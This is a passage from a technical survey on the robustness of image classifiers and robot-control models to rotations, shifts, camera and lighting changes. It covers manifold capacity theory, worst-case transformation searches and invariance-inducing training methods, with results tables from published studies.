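The small ball is much harder to separate than the wide set, even though its radius is less than a seventh as large, because it extends by 0.04 towards every hyperplane. The wide set extends by 0.3 in its own ten directions but only by about 0.017 towards a typical hyperplane.

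The rule is an approximation for large D and small R. For the wide set, the exact formula for balls gives 0.60 instead of 0.55. At R = 1 the exact capacity is 2/(D + 1), or 0.18 for D = 10, twice what the rule gives. Chung and colleagues later improved the approximation by dividing κ by √(1 + R²), because the points of a large ball are farther from the origin than its centre. This gives 0.58 for the wide set and 0.17 for R = 1 and D = 10.

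The theory assumes that positions, orientations and labels are random, but in real classes none of them are. Photographs of ships resemble one another and share a label, which helps a classifier. Unequal class sizes also help. If only one point in ten has the label +1 and the hyperplane doesn't have to pass through the origin, the capacity for points rises from 2 to about 3.9. According to Chung and colleagues, large sets lose this advantage once R² is well above the inverse of the rarer label's share, or 10 in this example.

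### Radius and dimension of other shapes

D is the dimension of the reachable set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, and can be much larger than the number m of nuisance parameters. The convex hull matters because a hyperplane with a whole set on one side also has every weighted average of the set's members on that side. For example, a linear classifier that correctly classifies all shifted versions of a photograph also correctly classifies their double exposures, which are averages of two shifted versions.

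Chung and colleagues use anchor points to define a radius and a dimension for any shape. The vector w with the largest margin is a weighted sum of at most one point from each set's convex hull, and this point is the set's anchor point. The anchor point moves when the other sets move, so each set has a distribution of anchor points. The effective radius is the root mean square distance of these points from the set's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. The effective dimension is the average of (t·s)², where t is the random normal vector that describes the influence of the other sets and s is the unit vector from the centre to the anchor point. For small balls, these equal the actual R and D. For other shapes with an effective dimension of about 5 or more, the capacity is close to that of a ball with the same effective radius and dimension.

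One example is a closed curve with a single parameter, such as the images of an object as it turns through a full circle. If the curve bends through D dimensions, its effective dimension is roughly 2 ln D when it is small, or about 6 for D = 20. As the curve grows, its effective dimension rises towards 20. Variation in a single nuisance parameter can therefore be as hard for a linear classifier to handle as a ball of many dimensions.

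For a small ellipsoid, the effective dimension is the participation ratio of its squared radii. Chung and colleagues computed it for the images of one ImageNet class in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The ellipsoid extended in 1,023 directions, but its effective dimension was only about 15. This figure applies only when the ellipsoid is shrunk to about 3 per cent of its actual size or less, and above that the effective dimension rises rapidly.

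### What trained networks do to the sets

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured these quantities layer by layer in networks trained on ImageNet. For each of 50 classes, they used the 10% of images that a trained network scored highest. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the average effective dimension fell from above 80 at the pixels to about 20 at the last feature layer, and the average radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Under the corrected rule, these averages correspond to a rise in capacity from about 0.02 to about 0.11.

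The starting values are weak evidence about photographs. For M random points per set, the theory predicts a radius of 1.46 and a dimension of 0.73M, so roughly 110 random points would give a dimension of about 80. Cohen and colleagues found that classes at the pixel level were almost indistinguishable from random groups of images. The improvement in later layers is much better evidence, because it largely disappeared when they gave the network random weights or shuffled the images among the classes.

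They also measured reachable sets in the sense used here, making each one by shifting or shearing a single 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet image and adding samples until the capacity stopped changing. The shifts and shears had one or two parameters and moved the object's corners by up to 16 pixels. For the sets with the most variation, the capacity in the last layer was almost 100 times that at the pixel level. For shifted images, the effective dimension fell sharply in the first convolutional layer, which applies the same filters at every position.

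For sets with a radius up to 1, the effective dimension with both horizontal and vertical shifts was the sum of the dimensions for each shift alone, while the radius was about the same as for one shift. For larger sets, the dimension was more than the sum, which suggests the two shifts no longer act independently.

To find out whether radius or dimension mattered more, Cohen and colleagues replaced the class sets with balls. Balls with the dimension measured in a layer but the radius from the pixel level reached 90 per cent of the actual capacity in early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones. Changing only the radius increased capacity little. Most of the gain therefore comes from lower dimension, although in the last layers the smaller radius also contributes a good deal.

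Single operations often have mixed effects. Replacing negative values with zero usually reduces the radius but raises the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, reduces both but tends to make the centres more similar. Only sequences of operations with trained weights improved the geometry consistently.

This shows that a good hyperplane exists for random labels, but a network's last layer may use a different one. It also leaves open how many training images it takes to find a good hyperplane.

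### Norm balls inside a network

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, used the product R√D, which they call manifold width, to compare defences against adversarial examples. They studied three main kinds of ImageNet network with 50 layers:

- one with ordinary training;
- one with adversarial training at an L∞ radius of 4/255;
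- VOneNets, whose first layers imitate the primate visual cortex and add random noise to their responses.

The first measurements used sets of 50 images from each of 50 classes. As the attack grew stronger, the sets widened fastest in the ordinary network, more slowly in the VOneNets and slowest in the adversarially trained one. In these experiments, the capacity in the last layer before classification predicted accuracy across networks and attack strengths.

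They then made 50 perturbed versions of each of 100 images, within an L∞ ball of radius up to 8/255, and measured the width of each group at each layer. The width stayed roughly constant in the adversarially trained network but grew from layer to layer in the ordinary one. Adversarial training seems to stop the network from magnifying small pixel changes. The measurement describes only the sampled part of the ball, because 50 points span at most 49 of its many dimensions. The samples also came from a one-step attack, though random perturbations gave similar results.

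The VOneNets also widened the groups, although they were more robust than the ordinary network. Their noise spreads even an unchanged image into a cloud of responses, and the responses to weak attacks fall largely within this cloud. Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell clean responses from attacked ones, and it did worse as the attack got weaker. Low width is therefore not the only way to withstand small perturbations. But more noise also makes different classes overlap, which lowers accuracy on unchanged images. None of these experiments measured natural changes such as shifts or rotations.

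### Correlated sets

Chung and colleagues expect separation to be harder when the sets' centres are correlated. But it can be easier if the sets vary in the same directions, because w then has to be perpendicular to only D directions in total, instead of PD.

Brightness is an extreme case because adding the same amount to every pixel value moves all photographs in the same direction, as long as no value reaches the cap. A linear classifier on pixels can ignore this direction by giving up one dimension, so the capacity stays close to 2 however much the brightness changes. If each photograph could move any distance in its own random direction, the capacity would be 2/3. Shifts are less favourable than brightness changes because the direction a photograph moves in depends on its edges.

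Cohen and colleagues extended the theory to correlated centres by assuming that a few shared components cause the correlation. They removed these components by projecting every set onto the space perpendicular to them, then applied the original formulas. The correlation between centres fell from layer to layer in trained networks but mostly stayed high in untrained ones. Randomising the centres raised the capacity, especially in the first layers. Correlations between the directions of variation had only a small effect on capacity in these networks, so the advantage in the brightness example may be uncommon in them.

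Measuring capacity directly also avoids assumptions about correlation. Cohen and colleagues projected the sets onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until a hyperplane could separate only half of the random labellings. The measured capacity is P divided by the number of dimensions at that point, and it agreed well with the theory. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses this simulated capacity as its basic definition. The simulation includes any correlations between the sets, but it doesn't separate the effects of radius, dimension and correlation as a formula can.

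*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends capacity to regression, where a linear readout must reproduce a number instead of a label, within a given tolerance. It models P spheres, each with D dimensions, and allows correlations among all their centres and directions of variation. A matrix with P(D + 1) rows and columns describes these correlations. Without them, the capacity formula reduces to a calculation for a single sphere.

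## Searching the reachable set for the worst case

Training against the worst parameter value, or measuring worst-case accuracy, requires searching Δ for each image. Attacks in a norm ball usually follow a gradient, but a search over only three parameters doesn't have to.

### Grid, random draws and gradient ascent

Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches over the rotation angle and the two shifts.

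The grid search takes evenly spaced values of each parameter and runs the classifier on the image produced by every combination. An image counts as a failure if the classifier is wrong at any grid point. With n values for each of m parameters, this takes n^m classifications per image, and halving the spacing multiplies that number by 2^m. Ten values per parameter give 1,000 combinations for three parameters and a million for the six parameters of a general affine map (shifts, rotation, scaling and shear). Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and 5 positions along each axis, for a total of 775 grid points.

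The worst-of-k search draws k settings at random from Δ and keeps the one with the highest loss. If the classifier fails on a share p of Δ, the probability of finding a failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Ten draws have an 89 per cent chance of finding a failure if failures fill a fifth of Δ, but only a 10 per cent chance if they fill a hundredth. The formula doesn't contain m, but p often depends on m. A failure region that covers a tenth of each parameter's range fills a thousandth of the box when m = 3 and a millionth when m = 6. Random sampling therefore avoids exponential growth in the number of draws only when failures fill a large share of Δ.

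Gradient ascent on δ goes as follows:

1. Start at a random δ and build the image G(x, δ).
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that image's pixel values.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ to get one slope per parameter. The jth slope is the sum, over all pixels, of g times the jth tangent vector, so it is large when parameter j changes the pixels to which the loss is sensitive.
4. Move δ a small step in the direction of Jᵀg, return it to the box if it has left, and repeat from the new image.

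Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, each a hundredth of the parameter range, which is enough to cross the box. This search needs the network's gradients, whereas the other two need only its outputs.

### What the three searches found

The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training. Images in all three datasets could be rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They could also be shifted by up to 3 pixels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by up to 24 pixels in ImageNet, whose images were 299 pixels wide.

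| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw. Ten random draws lowered it much more, and the grid lowered it the most. Testing the CIFAR-10 network by gradient ascent alone would have given a worst-case accuracy of 62.7 per cent, when it was at most 2.8 per cent.

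Some CIFAR-10 photographs must fail over much of the box and others only in small parts of it, because ten draws left 20 per cent of them correctly classified. If every photograph failed at the same rate, 39 per cent of settings, ten draws would have left less than 1 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed at few grid points, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth or more of them.

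Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2 per cent when the grid included only shifts and 24.7 per cent when it included only rotations. On MNIST, combining the two had the largest effect. Accuracy was 89.8 per cent with shifts alone and 71.0 per cent with rotations alone, so even if they affected entirely different digits, together they would account for a loss of 38 points. The full grid caused a loss of 73 points. At least 35 per cent of the digits therefore failed only when rotated and shifted at once, and testing one parameter at a time would have missed them.

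Turning and shifting also push part of the picture out of the frame, which might explain some failures. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images padded with enough black to keep everything in view. Accuracy under the grid was still only 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, and it fell to 15.4 per cent on ImageNet, so lost content is not the main cause.

Adversarial training in an L∞ ball gave little protection against turns and shifts. A network trained this way classified 80.2 per cent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 6.0 per cent under the worst turn and shift in the grid. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 1.2 per cent on the same test, compared with 26.0 per cent for the ordinary network. When Engstrom and colleagues added L∞ perturbations to turned and shifted images, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the two separate losses.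 This fits the geometry, since the set of turned and shifted images hardly overlaps the L∞ ball.

The grid figures are still upper bounds, because only a proof can rule out failures between grid points.

### Why the gradient gets stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss on individual images against the rotation angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them low. Those for MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles at which an ImageNet classifier failed often formed several disconnected intervals.

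The photograph in the earlier example has a loss of 0.3 when turned 20 degrees one way and 4.6 when turned 25 degrees the other way. If both are peaks in the loss, a gradient search that starts at 10 degrees in the first direction may well stop at 20, while a grid search tries angles near both.

The loss isn't concave in the norm ball either, but this does less harm to attacks there, partly because the search has more directions to move in. A search in the interior of the ball gets stuck only where no small change to any of 3,072 pixel values raises the loss, whereas a search in Δ gets stuck if this is true of just three parameters. As a rough illustration, suppose that at each point with zero slope the loss is equally likely to curve upwards or downwards in each direction, independently of the others. One such point in eight would then be a peak with three parameters, and one in 2^3072 with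 3,072. Real losses don't fit this assumption, so the numbers mean little, but the comparison shows how extra dimensions can help an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues likewise suspect that the lack of concavity is so harmful because the dimension is low.

Distance probably matters as much, because rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of 3 pixels move a photograph far outside the range where the loss is nearly linear. If Δ allowed shifts of only a tenth of a pixel, gradient ascent would presumably work well even with a single parameter.

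The results also depend on the network. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 33.2 per cent, against 58.3 for one random draw, so the gradient was informative here. But ten random draws lowered it further, to 19.4 per cent. By contrast, gradient ascent did not lower the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, which was 66.1 per cent after the search and 66.0 on unchanged images. Accuracy could rise because the search starts from a random setting and this network did better on rotated images than on upright ones.

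### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

Robust training needs the inner search at every step. A full grid search would require hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training, and gradient ascent too often fails to find the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues instead made ten randomly varied copies of each training image, ran the network on all ten, and updated the weights using only the copy with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training.

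They compared it with ordinary data augmentation, which trains on one random copy. They also tried drawing from a wider range than the attack allows, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13 per cent of the image width. At test time, they added a vote in which the program classifies several copies of the incoming image, each randomly turned by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent, and outputs the most common label.

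| Accuracy under the grid (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| One random copy | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten copies | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst of ten, wider range | 97.9 | 71.2 | 50.2 |
| Worst of ten, wider range, with voting | 98.5 | 81.5 | 56.2 |

Training on random copies is nearly enough on MNIST. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points and raised accuracy under the grid by only 1.5, while training on the worst of ten random copies raised accuracy under the grid by 21 points without changing accuracy on unchanged images. Average accuracy can be misleading. The CIFAR-10 network trained on random copies was right on 90.9 per cent of randomly turned and shifted images, but its accuracy under the grid was 32 points lower.

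Voting helps when the settings at which the network fails are surrounded by settings at which it is right, because most of the copies then land where it is right. It helps little when the network fails over large areas. With ordinary training, voting raised the CIFAR-10 figure only from 2.8 to 7.9 per cent and lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6 to 80.4 per cent.

The protection also depends on the exact variation map, so a network can learn to withstand one B(x) and still be weak on another with the same angles and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random copies with black corners had 59.9 per cent accuracy under a grid search with black corners, but 40.6 per cent when a reflection of the image filled the corners. A network trained with reflections had 54.0 per cent accuracy on reflected corners and 41.5 per cent on black ones. Alternating between the two in training gave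 results close to the better figure in both tests.

### Searching for the nearest failure

Limits on the allowed angles and shifts are somewhat arbitrary. Fawzi and Frossard avoided setting them by looking for the shortest path, within the set of transformed images, from the original image to an image that the classifier labels differently. They used JᵀJ to measure the path's length in pixel space, so that rotations in degrees and shifts in pixels can be compared.

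Their method, Manitest, finds the shortest such path on a grid of transformations:

1. Give the untransformed image distance zero and every other grid point distance infinity.
2. Take the unsettled grid point with the smallest distance and settle it.
3. Run the classifier on the image at that point, and stop if the label has changed.
4. Otherwise, recompute the distances of the neighbouring points, using paths through the points already settled, and return to step 2.

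The search moves outward from the original in order of increasing distance, so the first failure it finds is the nearest one on the grid, apart from errors in the computed distances. The method resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest routes through a network, except that paths may also pass between grid points. Fawzi and Frossard spaced the points half a pixel apart in translation, 9 degrees in rotation and 0.1 in scale.

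The computed distances converge to the true ones as the grid gets finer if JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that every parameter moves the image equally and independently. Turns and shifts don't satisfy this condition. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that their matrices exceed the limit within which convergence is proven, though they found the estimates accurate on fine enough grids. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they intended the method for six or fewer.

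Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a gradient search called ManiFool. Let f be the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for some other class. At each step the search changes the parameters in the direction

−(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇f

This is the projection of the downhill direction onto the tangent space, written in terms of the parameters. Plain gradient ascent uses Jᵀ alone, so its direction depends on whether one measures angles in degrees or radians. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ removes that dependence and gives the step that lowers f fastest per unit of distance the image moves. ManiFool then applies the corresponding transformation, which keeps the image on the set, and adds part of the previous step to reduce the risk of getting stuck. The search stops when the label changes. ManiFool repeats it for each of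 the most likely wrong classes and keeps the shortest result.

#### Does it find the true minimum?

Engstrom and colleagues saw many peaks in the loss, so they consider it unclear how close ManiFool comes to what an exhaustive search would find.

Kanbak and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST digits and a small network, and they concede that Manitest is more accurate on its grid. For each method, the table gives the average distance to the nearest failure it found, divided by the norm of the image, and the time per image.

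| Allowed changes | ManiFool | Manitest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifts | 1.68 (2.6 s) | 1.54 (2.7 s) |
| Shifts and rotation | 1.40 (3.6 s) | 1.33 (23.9 s) |
| Shifts and scaling | 1.41 (6.2 s) | 1.32 (34.6 s) |
| Shifts, rotation and scaling | 1.26 (3.1 s) | 1.25 (29.5 s) |

ManiFool's distances are 1 to 9 per cent too long by this standard, and with three or four parameters it was five to ten times faster. This is much better than the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues would suggest, since that search missed most of the failures on MNIST too. One likely reason is that ManiFool can move any distance until the label changes and tries several wrong classes, while the other search makes one attempt to find a failure inside a fixed box.

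This answers the doubt for small networks on MNIST, on average, though the search may still have taken a long detour on some images. Kanbak and colleagues used only ManiFool on ImageNet, so there is no exhaustive result to compare it with, and its distances are upper bounds of unknown tightness. They used these distances to rank networks and found that within one family of architectures, deeper networks were more invariant. The ranking changed somewhat when they tested random transformations of a given length instead of searching for the nearest failure. For example, ResNets with 34 and 50 layers then did better than the VGG networks, an older convolutional design.

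Engstrom and colleagues also consider ManiFool less effective than the worst of ten draws for producing training images, and they attribute this to its gradient search. Kanbak and colleagues trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network for one more pass through the data on images transformed by ManiFool. The average distance to failure under affine changes rose from 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 after training on random transformations of similar length, so the search did help. The two groups allowed different transformations and measured robustness differently, so it is hard to tell whose training works better.

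### Average robustness and rare failures

If one wants only the average, the number of parameters hardly matters. In a later paper, Fawzi and Frossard, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, define average robustness as the mean probability that a classifier gives to the correct label, over images and over random settings of the nuisance parameters. To estimate it within an error t, except with probability η, it is enough to draw

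M ≥ ln(2/η) / (2t²)

images and transform each one at random. For an error of 0.02 and η = 0.05, this comes to about 4,600 images whether there are three nuisance parameters or three hundred.

Rare failures are harder to find, so Fawzi and Frossard searched for them with a random walk through Δ. Each step proposes a setting near the current one and scores both by the probability of a wrong label, weighted by how plausible the setting is. The walk moves to the new setting if its score is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. It therefore spends most of its time in regions where the classifier is likely to fail. The walk needs no gradient and can leave a low peak because it sometimes accepts a lower score, but it may still miss a failure region far from the others.

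They applied this to an MNIST network with a built-in module that straightens its input. The network's average robustness to mild affine changes was 0.96, but the walk still found slightly transformed 2s that a person could easily read and the network labelled 7, 8 or 3. Test error was also a poor guide to robustness. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, cut one network's test error from 1.16 to 0.68 per cent but left its average robustness practically unchanged.

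### Robot-control models under new cameras and lights

Most recent measurements on large models are averages. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They used tasks from LIBERO, an existing simulated set on which many of these models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and changed one factor at a time, including the camera and the lighting. They moved the camera up to twice as far away or around the scene by up to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They also varied the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows. Each change has only a few parameters.

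| Success rate (%) | Unchanged | Camera changed | Light changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. That describes a turn of 2 degrees better than a move of 75, but losses of up to 78 points are still large.

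The models resist new lighting partly because the robot has a second camera on its wrist. The tests moved only the camera that views the whole scene, and Fei and colleagues think that lighting changes also affect the wrist camera's close-up view less. When they blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts. A model can therefore withstand a change in one camera's image by relying on the other's, without having learned to ignore the change.

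Fei and colleagues found that two changes at once lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate more than their separate effects predict. If the effects were independent, the success rate under both changes would be the product of the two separate rates divided by the rate with no change. The researchers paired six kinds of change, ran 2,000 trials of each combination, and consistently measured lower rates than this. Testing one factor at a time therefore makes a model look safer than it is, as it does with MNIST digits that are both rotated and shifted.

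Retraining on varied scenes largely removed the problem with cameras, at least on average. Training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with these kinds of changes raised its success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under new cameras, and from 92.7 to 94.9 per cent under new lighting.

Results for models without such training still vary widely in 2026. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which expresses movements in a local frame that depends on what the camera sees, succeeded on 69.7 per cent of tasks under new cameras and 98.3 per cent under new lighting. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its model, w²VLA, lost only 1.6 points under new lighting but 78.8 points under new cameras, where it fell to 9.8 per cent. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 60.9 per cent under new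 cameras and 86.8 per cent under new lighting for a model that succeeds on 98.2 per cent of unchanged tasks. The best competitor in that comparison reached about 76 per cent under new cameras, 14.9 points higher. On average, then, the best models come close to solving changes of lighting but not changes of viewpoint.

None of these figures is a worst case. The finished benchmark has 10,030 task variants, of which 1,599 change the camera and 1,142 change the light. *DIVA* (2026) reports that an evaluation runs each variant once. The result is the share of variants that succeed. Worst-case accuracy would be the share of tasks that succeed under every allowed camera, which could be far lower. The retrained model's 92.8 per cent is close to the 90.9 per cent scored by the CIFAR-10 network, which scored only 58.9 per cent under the grid. Robots may not have a similar gap between average and worst-case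 accuracy, but the average can't rule one out.

*Eva-VLA* (2025) does search for bad cases. It describes object rotations by their angles and lighting by four parameters, and looks for the distribution of settings that disturbs the model's movements most on average. This is closer to the inner maximisation, although the worst distribution is a less severe test than the worst single setting. Searching also takes much more work here than for image classifiers, because checking one setting means running the robot through a whole task. A grid of 775 settings for a single task would take 775 runs.

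### Recognising a rotation and ignoring it

A robust classifier gives the same label at every δ, whereas estimating how far a picture is turned requires an output that changes with δ. A low score on estimating rotation is therefore no evidence that a model lacks robustness to it. A model whose output didn't depend on rotation at all would be perfectly robust to it but could estimate the angle no better than chance.

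In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) turned photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise and asked multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, to choose the correct angle. They first removed pictures that look much the same when turned, such as a tabletop seen from above. The table gives accuracy on the 50 images on which they also tested people.

| Accuracy (%) | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
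| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

GPT-5 averages 50 per cent on pictures turned on their side, which is what a model would score if it always recognized that the picture was on its side but guessed the direction at random. The other two models score close to this. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with telling left turns from right turns. They date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

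Niu and colleagues also improved accuracy by voting. They turned each test picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked GPT-4o for the angle of each copy, subtracted the turn they had added, and took the most common answer. One of the four copies is always upright and another is upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises those two. Its accuracy on pictures turned by 270 degrees rose from 21 to 86 per cent. The method needs four calls per picture and a short list of possible angles, so it doesn't extend easily to arbitrary rotations.

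Models can also fail to recognise a change in viewpoint or fail to ignore one. *Lost in Space?* (2026) asked vision-language models how the camera had moved between two pictures, and the best of them did worse than SIFT, a classical method that matches small details between images. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether models can ignore a viewpoint change by showing them a demonstration of a task and asking how far along the task was in a new picture. Most did substantially worse when the new picture came from a different viewpoint than the demonstration, with especially large drops among small and medium-sized models.

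## Building in invariance and the training data it saves

If a classifier is right about x and its output is constant on B(x), it is right about every image in that set. Training on the worst δ that a search can find encourages constant output only indirectly. The alternatives are random augmentation, a penalty on differences between predictions within a set, a penalty on change in the output along the tangent vectors, and an architecture whose output can't change within a set. These methods require different things of G and fail in different cases.

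### Random copies

Data augmentation trains the network on G(x, δ) with a random δ and the original label. It assumes only that we can generate the varied images and that they keep their label. G need not be differentiable, and its changes need not be reversible, so crops and fitted weather maps both work.

Augmentation lowers the average loss but can leave many rare failures, as the CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues showed. It also covers only the kinds of change used to make the copies. The wrong kind can make a network less robust, as Barbany Mayor (2020) found in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*. MNIST networks trained on the digits plus a fixed set of mirror images got 14 per cent right under the worst of ten random turns and shifts, compared with 27 per cent for networks trained without mirror images.

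### A penalty on disagreement

Augmentation pulls each prediction towards the label separately. One can also pull the predictions within a set towards each other, by minimising the average of

ℓ(x, y; w) + λ × max over δ ∈ Δ of D( f(G(x, δ)), f(x) )

Here f(x) is the list of the network's outputs, D measures the difference between two such lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D can be the squared distance or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities and is zero only if they agree. The penalty also responds to changes in confidence that leave the label the same. In practice the maximum again cannot be computed exactly, so a random draw, the worst of ten draws or a few gradient steps replace it.

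Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) prove in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* that, if the data are unlimited and the network can represent every function that is constant on each set, every network that minimises the worst-case loss is constant on each set. This is because replacing varying predictions within a set with the best single prediction lowers that loss. If the label also depends only on which set an image belongs to, invariance does not reduce accuracy on unchanged images.

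The proof requires that the sets do not overlap, but the sets B(x) can. If the data contain a 6 at every angle, a classifier that is constant within 30 degrees of each image must give every rotation the same label, including the 180-degree rotation, which is a 9. Yang and colleagues avoid this by defining a set as the range of versions of one picture that occurs in the data. Nobody knows where in its range a given image lies, so their training searches a range wide enough to get from one end to the other, which includes some images outside the set.

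#### Results on the grid

Yang and colleagues trained networks with 32 layers and tested them on the same grid of 775 rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table are averages over five training runs. The last two rows are for a 44-layer network with built-in symmetry under 90-degree rotations, reflections and shifts.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Unchanged images | Grid |
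| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| Random copies | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random copies, KL penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst of ten | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst of ten, KL penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Gradient search, KL penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 |
| Symmetric network | 93.4 | 16.9 |
| Symmetric network, random rotations | 93.1 | 71.6 |

Adding the penalty to random copies gained 15 points, more than searching for the worst of ten did, with much less computation. Increasing the search from ten draws to twenty raised grid accuracy under one form of the KL penalty only from 77.3 to 77.5 per cent, and training took about three times as long.

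On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adding the penalty to worst-of-ten training raised grid accuracy from 90.4 to 92.7 per cent. Accuracy on unchanged images was 96.1 per cent, compared with 95.5 for ordinary training. House numbers already appear at many angles, so learning to ignore the angle helps on the ordinary test set too. On CIFAR-10, robust training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 0.3 to 2.8 points for the 32-layer networks in the table, and by 4.3 points for one variant with a squared-distance penalty. These losses don't contradict the theorem, which is about unlimited data and exact minimisation.

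The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test set. But the penalised networks did better over a wide range of λ, so this choice can't explain a gain of six points or more.

Gradient search works surprisingly well in training, given how poor an attack it is. A network trained with it, without a penalty, scored 89.9 per cent when the same kind of search attacked it but 69.7 per cent on the grid. Training probably needs only copies that are harder than average, and the search starts from a new random point each time, whereas a test has to find the particular setting that fails.

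To see how much the coarse grid misses, Yang and colleagues repeated some tests with 7,500 settings, with angles about 0.8 degrees apart and shifts two thirds of a pixel apart. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 70.4 to 68.3 per cent with worst-of-ten training and from 75.9 to 74.6 per cent with a squared-distance penalty. No network in the comparison lost more than 2.5 points, so the coarse grid overstates robustness slightly but ranks the methods in the same order.

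#### From three parameters to six

Barbany Mayor replaced independent random draws with a search that remembers each training image from one pass through the data to the next:

1. Start from the worst setting found so far for this image.
2. Draw a new setting from a normal distribution around it.
3. If the new setting is worse for the network, keep it and widen the distribution by a factor of 1.5.
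4. Otherwise narrow the distribution by about 10 per cent.

On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, the new search with fifty tries per image gave 90.1 per cent accuracy on the grid, compared with 87.2 per cent for the worst of ten random draws. With only ten tries, the new search gave 86.2 per cent, so the gain may come from the extra computation alone. A comparison with the worst of fifty random draws would settle this, but none was run.

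The more important result is that accuracy fell sharply when shear and separate scaling along each axis raised the number of parameters from three to six. With three parameters, a network trained on the worst of ten draws scored 96.8 per cent against ten random draws and 87.2 per cent against all 775 grid settings. With six, the same training gave 75.9 per cent against ten random draws and 39.6 per cent against a hundred. The remembering search did worse than random draws with six parameters, and one of its three training runs largely failed. Both sampling methods therefore deteriorate quickly as m grows, even on a dataset as easy as MNIST.

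### Tangent methods and large motions

For small changes, derivatives can replace the search. Let f now be a single output of the network, and let h be a small change in the parameters. Then f(G(x, h)) − f(x) is approximately ∇fᵀJh. If the entries of h are independent and random, with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared difference is

σ² × the sum over j of (∇fᵀJ_j)²

where J_j is the tangent vector for parameter j. Tangent propagation, a method from the early 1990s, adds this sum to the training loss. It is thus the small-change limit of a squared-distance penalty on random copies, but it requires no copies, only the tangent vectors at the training image.

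The tangent vectors exist only if the image changes smoothly under the transformation, which rules out perfectly sharp edges and nearest-pixel copying. A more serious problem is that a network's output can have zero derivative along these vectors at the training image and still change when the image shifts by three pixels.

The tangent distance of Simard and colleagues, which compares images by way of their tangent spaces, has the same limitation, and for the soft round spot one can calculate it. Shift a spot of width s by t pixels, and estimate the shift by projecting the new picture onto the tangent space at the old position. The estimate is

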